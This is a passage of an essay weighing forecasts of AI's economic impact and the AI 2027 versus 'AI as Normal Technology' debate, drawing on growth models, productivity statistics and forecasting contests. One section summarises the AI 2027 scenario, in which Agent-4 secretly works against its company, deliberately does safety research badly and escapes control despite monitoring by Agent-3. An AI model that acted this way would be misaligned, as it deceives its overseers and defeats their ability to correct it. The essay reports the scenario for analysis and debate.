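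In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. The Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI, published the paper, but the modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate, and the paper presents all three scenarios as illustrations. In its survey of American adults, the median answers matched the substantial scenario, with GDP 8% higher by 2030. The economists in the table agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how much work AI will be able to do and how soon firms will use it, and no data from 2024 could have settled either question.

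### How growth could explode

The best-known study of much faster growth is Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. Davidson defines explosive growth as gross world product, the combined output of all countries, growing by more than 30% a year, and asks how likely this is by 2100. In a shorter summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), he notes that the world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30% a year, it would double about every 2.6 years.

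Davidson's argument starts with the last 10,000 years, over which growth sped up a great deal. One explanation is a feedback loop in which more output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output again. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Since then, as Discover explains, labour has been the one major input that an economy can't increase by reinvesting. If AI can replace human labour, the loop returns, because output buys more AI, which raises output again.

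A small model shows how much this requires. Suppose an economy's machines and buildings are worth three years of its output, it invests a quarter of its output, and 5% of its capital wears out each year. With a fixed number of workers, doubling the capital would raise output by only about a quarter, because there would be nobody to run most of the new machines. If AI and robots can do every job, doubling the capital doubles output. The economy then grows at

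0.25 ÷ 3 − 0.05 = 0.033, or 3.3% a year

with no population growth and no new ideas. That would be remarkable, but it is about the rate the world economy has had since 1900. To reach 30% a year, each unit of capital would have to produce 4.2 times as much. Very cheap AI and robots could bring this about, though Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* stresses how uncertain their costs are. So could better technology, if AI replaces researchers as well as other workers. Each improvement would then pay for more AI researchers, who would find further improvements, and growth would keep accelerating as long as new ideas did not become harder to find faster than the researchers multiplied.

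The result therefore depends on the assumption that AI can replace people almost completely, in both research and ordinary production. If some necessary work still needs people, the number of people limits growth again.

*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects forecasts of very fast growth from people in the AI industry. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested growth of 10% to 15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that growth could reach 30% a year and beyond in the decade ahead. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year. Moll and Imas, both economists, accept that standard growth theory allows such rates. They recommend first asking how much richer people will be in fifteen years, then working out the growth rate.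 Becoming twice as rich in that time, which sounds like a lot, takes only 4.7% growth a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich, and 30% would make them about fifty times as rich.

### Bottlenecks

The economist William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that sectors with slow productivity growth can hold back the whole economy, even when other sectors grow quickly. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of an economy that only writes think-pieces and constructs buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the economy may only double in size, because think-pieces can't replace buildings. This is Amdahl's law again. If each activity took half of all working time and people want the two in fixed proportions, the same output now takes 0.5 + 0.5/100 of the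 time it used to, so the economy can produce about 1.98 times as much.

The strength of the objection depends on how well people can make do with more of one thing and less of another. Economists describe this with a parameter, ρ. When ρ is very negative, tasks are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without the other. As it rises toward zero, substitution becomes easier. Suppose people spread their work evenly over many tasks, AI takes over a share β of them at no cost, and everyone moves to the tasks that remain. Output then rises to

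(1 − β)^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

times its old level. If AI takes over half the tasks, the result approaches 2 for shoe-like tasks, as in the example of the buildings. With ρ = −0.65, which Epoch AI, a research group, uses as the default in its own growth model, the result is 5.8.

Both results are ceilings, so growth stops when the economy reaches them unless AI takes over more tasks. If AI automated half of all tasks within five years, a 5.8-fold rise would mean growth of 42% a year, compared with 6% a year if the rise were spread over thirty years. The main reply to the bottleneck objection is therefore that fast automation of part of the economy can produce a few years of explosive growth even though people remain necessary for the rest. In Epoch AI's model, growth above 30% requires AI to automate roughly 50% to 70% of tasks, and much tighter bottlenecks typically do not prevent a large acceleration.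 Epoch AI nevertheless calls the speed of its default results "far too aggressive to be plausible".

The reply is mathematically correct, but it assumes that displaced office workers can quickly become builders and nurses, and that ρ stays the same when half of all work changes. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy warns that simplifications that are harmless in ordinary times may matter a great deal when economists stretch a model this far. His opponent, the forecaster Tamay Besiroglu, answers that growth accelerated after the invention of farming and again with the Industrial Revolution, and that poor countries catching up with rich ones have often grown by more than 10% a year. The catching-up countries are weaker evidence, since they could copy existing technology.

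Moll and Imas add conditions that have little to do with technology. Consumers must keep spending on what AI produces instead of turning to personal services or scarce land, and somebody must have the income to buy the extra output and a reason to invest in producing it. AI must not cause cyber incidents that destroy much of the gain. They think it unlikely that all the conditions will hold in the next ten to fifteen years. They consider 4% to 5% growth a much more reasonable baseline, though they decline to call it a forecast.

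### What the US figures show

US labour productivity, or output per hour worked outside farming, rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The rise in the quarter itself was about 0.9%, which would amount to 3.6% if it continued for a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports an increase of 2.1% over the full year to that quarter, which is better evidence about a trend than the 3.6% figure.

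*Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), written by the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson for the Economic Innovation Group, reviews the data. Labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year through the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since the middle of 2022. Ten years at the faster rate would leave GDP per person about 7% higher than ten years at the old rate. The extra 0.7 percentage points a year are close to what Aghion and Bunel expected from AI and about ten times what Acemoglu expected. But the acceleration began when investment in AI was still small compared with the economy, and Syverson thinks this timing is evidence against AI being the only initial cause. The wave of new businesses and job changes that came with the pandemic fits the start of the acceleration better, though AI may have begun to contribute since then.

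Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), staff economists at the Federal Reserve, reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, but they think large and lasting effects are likely. They find clearer effects on investment and prices. Demand from data centres has made memory chips more expensive, and AI has raised headline inflation.

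The investment boom also makes labour productivity harder to interpret. RAND divides labour productivity growth into improvements in workers' skills, growth in the capital each worker uses, and total factor productivity. A country that invests heavily in expensive chips can raise output per hour through the extra capital alone, before anyone has found a better way to work. Fortune (2026) reported that labour productivity and total factor productivity were moving in opposite directions in May 2026. Over a longer period, Syverson finds the same acceleration in both. Acemoglu's forecast is about total factor productivity, so a strong quarter for labour productivity doesn't refute it.

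The strongest evidence that AI is already raising productivity comes from comparing industries. If AI is responsible, productivity should have accelerated most in the industries that use it most, such as finance and information. Syverson measured how much more each sector contributed to national productivity growth in 2019–2025 than in 2007–2019, and compared this with the share of its firms that used AI, weighted by firm size. Sectors with higher AI use tended to have larger increases, but the correlation was weak enough that chance could explain it. Retail weakens the correlation because its productivity rose sharply although few retailers use AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong, though Syverson admits that excluding it means treading on "thin statistical ice".

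Highfill and Samuels, economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), found a more favourable result in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. Their main model links AI to higher productivity and lower use of inputs, but the results were less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread. They had to estimate its spread indirectly because the national accounts, which the BEA compiles, have no separate entry for AI. Their study and Syverson's comparison count against saying flatly that AI has had no effect on productivity, but both would be compatible with a small effect.

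### Workers' pay and firms' profits

Researchers can look for effects more precisely by studying individual workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations that AI chatbots might affect, including teachers, journalists and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared people who had started using chatbots with people who had not, before and after the tools arrived. In the 2025 version of the study, they found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Workers did save about 3% of their hours on average.

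This null result is useful because the study was large enough to detect a modest effect. A prediction that chatbots would raise or cut pay in these jobs by 5% within two years would have been wrong. But pay can stay the same while productivity rises if employers keep the gains or workers spend the saved time on other things. The Danish data also end in 2024, before AI agents could do a day's work on their own.

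Firms' accounts have been disappointing as well. The consultancy McKinsey reported in 2025 that more than 80% of companies using generative AI saw no tangible effect on their overall operating profit, although many companies in its survey reported lower costs in particular departments. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites this finding alongside successful experiments in which call-centre workers became 14% more productive with an AI assistant and programmers finished a task almost 56% faster. In October 2026 the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo said that AI had still brought no financial payoff outside technology firms. Even if that is true, profit is an imperfect test of a technology's value. If every law firm drafts contracts in half the time and competition forces them all to cut their fees, their clients benefit but the firms' profits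 may not change.

### Why the totals cannot settle the matter yet

National statistics are much better at testing the largest forecasts than the smallest. Growth of 30% a year would be obvious, but Acemoglu's estimate, spread over ten years, comes to less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Official labour productivity figures can change by more than that from one quarter to the next for reasons unrelated to AI, so even if he is right, the national totals may never clearly show the effect. Current figures also cannot refute Davidson, because he asked about growth by 2100.

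New technologies also take time to spread, a point central to the account of AI by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Computers, for example, took decades to show up in the productivity figures. Baily and his co-authors distinguish three kinds of invention by how long they keep raising growth. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while workplaces were installing it. The electric dynamo had a longer effect because it led factory owners to rearrange their machines and invent new processes. The microscope made research itself more productive. Baily and his co-authors think generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, which suggests a large eventual effect but not a quick one.

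Part of the effect may also be missing from the statistics. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a day, and it takes ten of them off their usual work to reorganise the firm around AI. Output falls to 90 units with the same 100 employees, so measured productivity falls by 10%. If the ten had been putting up an office building, the building would have counted as output, but a better way of organising work usually doesn't. Later the reorganisation raises output to 110 units. The statistics then exaggerate the improvement, because they leave out the earlier investment that helped to produce it. Economists call this dip and later overshoot the productivity J-curve. Syverson, who studied it with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, reports that for other technologies productivity could be understated for well over ten years.

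The J-curve is a good reason not to treat weak figures as proof that AI has failed, but it gives little reason to expect success, because a technology with little effect would produce weak figures too. Anyone who uses it to defend a large forecast should say when they expect the overshoot. The Federal Reserve (2026) has published a guide to the indicators that would show AI's effects spreading beyond investment to jobs and productivity, and in July it saw only limited signs of this. Share prices, by contrast, had responded strongly to news about AI.

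The low forecasts also have a weakness, because Acemoglu's inputs come from studies of AI systems from about 2023. Since then, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete has doubled many times, and AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These advances do not establish what share of tasks firms will automate, but they make Acemoglu's assumption of 4.6% harder to defend. He acknowledged in 2024 that AI might suddenly become able to do many more tasks than he had assumed, or might transform scientific research, but he thought neither was likely.

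### Growth and general intelligence

In his interview with Lichtenberg, Acemoglu said that huge productivity gains from automation would "really, really need something close to AGI". He doubts that such systems are near, because current models can't sense the mood of a room and often fail where human judgment matters most. In October 2026 he still granted that AI had impressive capabilities, but suggested that its makers might be creating "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence" (Gans, 2026, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*).

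His low forecast differs from the explosive ones largely because they make different assumptions about whether AI will soon be able to do most of what people do. If it can, his figures for the share of tasks and the savings are far too low, and Hulten's shortcut no longer applies. Otherwise, the loop in Davidson's model never closes.

People who agree about AI's capabilities can still disagree about how much bottlenecks will limit economic growth. Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way, but they have bet that growth in US GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. The threshold is generous to them, because they call growth above 10% extremely unlikely but would still win if it reached 14%.

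## AI 2027 against AI as Normal Technology

Moll and Imas could offer a bet because anyone can look up US GDP. Two groups with rival accounts of AI's future have spent more than a year looking for something as easy to check that would settle their disagreement. Both accounts appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes month by month how AI might surpass people at every mental task by the end of 2027. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world profoundly but over decades. The two groups have since debated in public, answered each other in print and written a joint statement.

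### The scenario

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on models that can help with AI research. In mid-2026 the Chinese government merges the research of the country's AI companies and starts gathering their chips at a single site beside a nuclear power plant. Late that year, a cheap version of OpenBrain's model Agent-1 throws the job market for junior programmers into turmoil.

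In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's work on algorithms, and in February Chinese spies steal the model. By March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 have helped build Agent-3, which programs better than any person. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. Yet progress on algorithms is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because experiments still take computing power and Agent-3 is not yet good at choosing which ones to run. The speed-up reaches tenfold in June and about fiftyfold in September, when Agent-4 makes a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week.

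By then the company can no longer control Agent-4. Training has rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks and appearing honest, and it secretly works against the company. The company uses Agent-3 to monitor Agent-4 and finds that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when random noise disrupts its processing, as if it had been devoting part of its ability to doing that work badly. In October someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the race with China continues and one in which the company slows down and people stay in control.

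| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human programmer's work in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all mental work in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
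| Superintelligence | Every mental task, much better than the best person | December 2027 |

AI 2027 dates its later milestones by estimating how long each step would take human researchers alone, then adjusting for how much AI would speed them up. To use invented figures, a step that would take people four years would take four months if AI made research twelve times as fast on average. Faster research also uses up the available discoveries sooner. AI 2027 gives the example of a model whose training cost halves every year. A hundredfold speed-up would halve the cost every 3.65 days, but if only five to ten halvings are physically possible, progress would stop after 18 to 37 days. How far an intelligence explosion goes therefore depends on how much is left to discover, which nobody knows.

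A story this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, since every added detail lowers the chance that all of it is right. Eli Lifland, a co-author, accepts this trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), but thinks specific hypotheses are valuable even when any particular one is unlikely. AI 2027 also never said that superintelligence would probably arrive by 2027. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but Kokotajlo's median date was 2028, and the medians of Lifland and his co-author Thomas Larsen were 2031, so all three thought AGI was more likely to arrive after 2027 than by the end of it.

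### How the authors grade themselves

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the research group that Kokotajlo directs, compared the pace of real events with the pace in its scenario, since one wrong detail would prove little. A quantity that changes as fast as predicted scores 100%, and one that changes half as fast scores 50%. The overall pace was about 65%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI repairs faults in real software, *AI 2027* predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, to about $20 billion. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's events for 2027 would begin 32 months after publication instead of 21 and end after 51 months instead of 33, which would place them between late 2027 and mid-2029.

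The grade depends on debatable choices. A simple average gives 75%, but seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, so the AI Futures Project preferred to average by category. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete is on schedule when measured against one curve from the project's forecasting model, but a third behind the curve it originally published, which contained an error. In August 2026 the project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, because the project had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores. It also judged the passage on China less accurate than it had before, because it had seen no sign that the government had merged its AI projects.

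Their expected dates have moved in both directions. During 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later, from 2028 to 2030. He also forecasts when a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) brought his median for this forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, mainly because METR had estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic much more than they had assumed. If METR's estimate is right, this speed-up is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

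Forecasts should change when the evidence changes, and AI 2027's forecasters deserve credit for publishing their misses. But dates that move by a year or two within months must be uncertain by at least that much. The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. If 2027 ends without a superhuman researcher, the two sides may have to argue about whether the companies held back.

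### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slower change

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the stages between a discovery and its effects on society. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws change to suit them. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives the language model as an example of a method, an AI code editor as an example of a product, and individuals making their own simple apps as an example of early adoption. Each stage moves at its own speed, and the slowest determines how soon society is affected. If invention takes only a small part of the total time, then by Amdahl's law, AI that speeds up invention alone will bring those effects only slightly sooner.

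Much of the essay's evidence comes from work in which mistakes can do serious harm. In an earlier review of about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, Narayanan and Kapoor found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Adoption of generative AI has also been shallow. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used it, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

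The essay presents its thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat the technology. Readers can check the description now and the prediction later, but the prescription is advice to keep AI under control as a tool and make society more resilient. Narayanan and Kapoor attach no probabilities to any of it. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project complains that it could not get them to commit to a date. When the *AI 2027* team asks what the world will look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it will be "pretty much like the world in 2025". They decline to write scenarios for later decades because they think the outcome depends on choices people and institutions have yet to make.

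In September 2025 they published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They concede that many readers find the thesis "almost tautological", since hardly anyone denies that a technology must be used before it can affect society. They think it is still worth stating because it contradicts the belief in imminent superintelligence, and they note that two contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. They also told readers disappointed by GPT-5, OpenAI's main release of 2025, not to count their disappointment as evidence for the thesis. They expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its capabilities advance rapidly, so in their view a breakthrough shouldn't count against the thesis either. This position is consistent, but it means only evidence about adoption and its effects can test the thesis.

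Narayanan has named at least one thing that would change his mind. A commenter in the online discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* recalls him saying that he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That condition specifies an outcome and a date, but not how often the assistant may fail. More recently, in the talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He is open about this limit, but it exempts the thesis from the event that AI 2027 predicts. In the same talk he claimed, more boldly, that nothing companies achieve in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

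### What the critics say

The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads, so the software hospitals officially buy matters less than what doctors use on their own. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures are good evidence that professionals are using AI, but they don't show how much the work changed, since a doctor who asks a chatbot to check her treatment plan still works in the same hospital under the same rules.

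A better argument is that the scenario needs only AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI quickly. AI companies face little regulation, know their own models well and already use them for research. The obstacles that slow adoption in hospitals hardly apply to them, so slow adoption elsewhere is weak evidence against recursive self-improvement. It is stronger evidence against a rapid transformation of the rest of the world, unless a superintelligence could remove the obstacles. The AI Futures Project thinks it could, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

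Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would get that far. They argue that an AI system needs experience of the world as well as better algorithms. A program can learn chess within hours by playing against itself, but developers needed more than two decades to make cars drive themselves, because cars have to learn on real roads where mistakes kill people. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and it sees no reason why future AI should always need far more experience than people do. The example shows that learning to drive does not inherently require decades of data, but it does not show how to build a system that learns as efficiently as a teenager.

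*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from May 2026, questions the comparison with electricity. It argues that slow adoption reflects how institutions work and tells us little about the technology itself. It also argues that a change could take fifty years and still be unlike any before it, because AI can do the thinking that earlier inventions only helped people do. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) likewise calls AI "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept part of this, since they say that powerful technologies normally have unpredictable effects. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what "normal" means, which measurement can't settle.

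The economic evidence has so far looked normal. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) pointed out in May that US unemployment was still below 5% three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable to automation, had rising employment and wages. But *AI 2027* did not predict mass unemployment by then.

### What both sides expect

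Members of the two groups spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for a near-term question on which they strongly disagreed, and found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which both groups revised and published in Asterisk that November.

The statement defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can therefore do virtually everything they can, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it would stop being one if somebody developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. They think this probably won't happen before 2029, and that people will still do most jobs in early 2029. They consider it possible that AI will outscore human experts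 on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. Yet none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029, because a system can do well on average and occasionally fail in ways that no travel agent would.

They disagree about what comes later. At the time, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. *AI 2027* argues that companies could reach strong AGI quickly by automating their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would have to develop through use in the real world, which would slow it down.

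Both sides expected most people to keep their jobs for now, so Thompson's employment figures, like the growth figures so far, provide little evidence for one view over the other. They are stronger evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by now.

One of the shared expectations already looks too cautious. The statement says that AI systems in early 2029 will not be able to discover new science independently. But Williams notes that in 2026, less than a year after the statement, AI systems produced a computer-checked proof that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. If mathematics counts as science, both sides underestimated AI.

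The November 2026 forecast of a superhuman AI researcher also created a near-term disagreement between the two sides. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, so events in 2027 should favour one side or the other. But Lifland and his co-authors define the milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI, and no company is likely to face that choice openly. Both groups want better measures. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new research organisation to gather evidence on self-improvement, adoption and the bottlenecks between them.

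### A prediction that a contest could refute

Narayanan and Kapoor made one prediction that a contest could test. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly teams of people with simple automated tools. They argued that chance limits how well anyone can do at many real-world tasks, including this one, and that people are already close to the limit. They contrasted forecasting with chess, where fast computation gives machines a decisive advantage.

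A standard measure called the Brier score makes this limit precise. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose an event really has a 70% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70%, and her average score is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% has an average Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better, and no amount of skill can improve on that. A forecaster who says 60% averages 0.22. If trained people usually miss the true probability by ten percentage points, a perfect AI could therefore beat them by only 0.01 on such questions. Luck makes a much larger difference on any single question, because the worse forecaster wins by 0.13 whenever the event doesn't happen. It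 would take more than 300 independent questions of this kind to distinguish the perfect forecaster's lead clearly from chance.

The AI Futures Project agrees that some forecasting error is unavoidable but doubts that people have reached the minimum. It suggests that in 1980 Narayanan and Kapoor would have taken professional pundits for the best possible forecasters. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified superforecasters, and after that, teams and better ways of combining their forecasts improved on individuals. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never regarded the minimum as fixed. They say better polls can lower it, and AI may help human forecasters as well as compete with them.

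The best evidence so far comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. According to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. Metaculus also compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Their lead was 20 points in spring 2025.

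*AI is Not Normal Technology* had already listed this prediction among those that events had falsified or soon would. That was premature, because a tie fits the prediction, which allows AI to match trained people but not to beat them by much. The cup counts more against it, but Narayanan and Kapoor were talking about trained teams with tools, and winning an open contest usually takes some luck as well as skill. The two sides should expect different results from the next few contests. The bots should level off at about the human level if people are already near the limit, but pull ahead if there is still much room for improvement.

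To test the prediction, organisers could set several hundred geopolitical questions for an AI working alone and for a team of trained forecasters. They would have to decide beforehand what lead counts as meaningful, because the original prediction doesn't include a threshold. Five Metaculus points, a quarter of the professionals' lead in spring 2025, would be a reasonable choice. If the AI's lead exceeded that in two consecutive seasons, after allowing for chance, the prediction would be false. Because the prediction has no end date, no single contest could prove it true.

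The organisers would also have to restrict the human team to tools such as spreadsheets and averages of polls. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among the tools that extend human ability, but a team allowed to copy the best AI's answers can always at least match it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that comparing AI with people who use AI makes Narayanan and Kapoor's view true by definition, citing chess as an example. Teams of a person and a computer were once said to beat the strongest computer alone, but around 2013 the person stopped being useful.

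### Which side has forecast better

People who expected fast progress have predicted AI's capabilities more accurately than many of their critics. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of the Olympiad gold that it won in 2025. In a scenario written in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo predicted models that reason in written steps, gains from letting models compute for longer, sweeping controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. Williams judges that the scenario has held up surprisingly well.

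But one question and one scenario make a small sample, and people are more likely to remember a scenario from 2021 if it came true. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team had "no illusions that we’ll get as lucky as last time". Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of forecasts and finds more mixed results. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the best model reached 81%. But they expected only about half the revenue that leading AI companies earned. Narayanan and Kapoor's record is harder to score because they have made few predictions with dates.

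Kokotajlo's record on social effects is much weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor write that his 2021 predictions about society were mostly not even in the right direction, and that he conceded this in a discussion with one of them. *AI 2027* has so far also been more accurate about technology than about society. Kokotajlo and his coauthors consider its passage on automated coding very accurate, but they were wrong about the Chinese government, and their largest numerical error was in forecasting public attention to AI. They did forecast revenue well, even though it depends on customers.

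Capabilities are easier to forecast than social effects because people can extend long trends in computing power and test results, which a few companies with similar goals spend heavily to sustain. Social effects depend on how millions of people respond to the technology and to one another. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many people expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, which had not materialised by September 2025, while few expected chatbots' flattery to contribute to delusions in some users. Kokotajlo's success in 2021 is therefore a good reason to take seriously his forecast of when AI will automate programming, but it lends little support to his account of how the Chinese government will respond. Similarly, people who were right that society would adapt slowly may still be wrong about what AI will be able to do.

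### Right about speed, wrong about direction

Williams considers himself a "responsible" sceptic about imminent superintelligence, and he counts Narayanan as another. Responsible sceptics accept that AI is improving rapidly, and they don't assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could reproduce. They start from the premise that extraordinary events are rare, so anyone who predicts the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years needs exceptionally good evidence.

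Williams knows of no decisive sceptical argument. He argues that even the best ones show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and social change more gradual than the enthusiasts expect. They give no reason to think that AI is heading in a different direction.

This criticism applies better to people who call superintelligence a fairy tale than to Narayanan and Kapoor, who say in the joint statement that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks. Predicting the direction of change is also easier than predicting its date, and people often need to know the date. In 2015 Musk was right that cars would one day drive themselves, but a taxi driver who retrained that year because of his forecast would have left the job many years too early. A country with fifty years to adapt can let older workers retire and train younger ones for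 different jobs. With five years, it would have to find new work or incomes for people in the middle of their careers.

Williams thinks the faster version should weigh heavily in collective decisions because sceptics cannot rule it out. Some precautions make sense at either speed. In the joint statement, both groups support independent audits of advanced AI and protection for whistleblowers, and oppose giving current systems autonomous control of nuclear weapons or data centres. They also want governments to watch for any company whose AI begins to improve very rapidly in secret.

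## Whether AI has sped up research

Researchers can now measure recursive self-improvement more directly than other parts of the intelligence-revolution claim, because AI companies already use AI to build AI. The first careful measurement, a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, went against the claim. Sixteen experienced open-source programmers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and a random draw decided whether AI was allowed for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

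The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so the slowdown it found is out of date. The programmers' mistake still matters because they believed AI was helping them when it was slowing them down, and much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

### A trial that stopped working

METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers now took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals range from a sizeable reduction in time to a 9% increase, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

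METR doesn't trust these figures, because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. AI would save her 22% overall, but if she held back those two, the trial would show only 5%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

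METR concluded that AI was probably helping programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more. The programmers' reluctance to give up AI is only weak evidence that it was helping them more, because people in the first trial also believed AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

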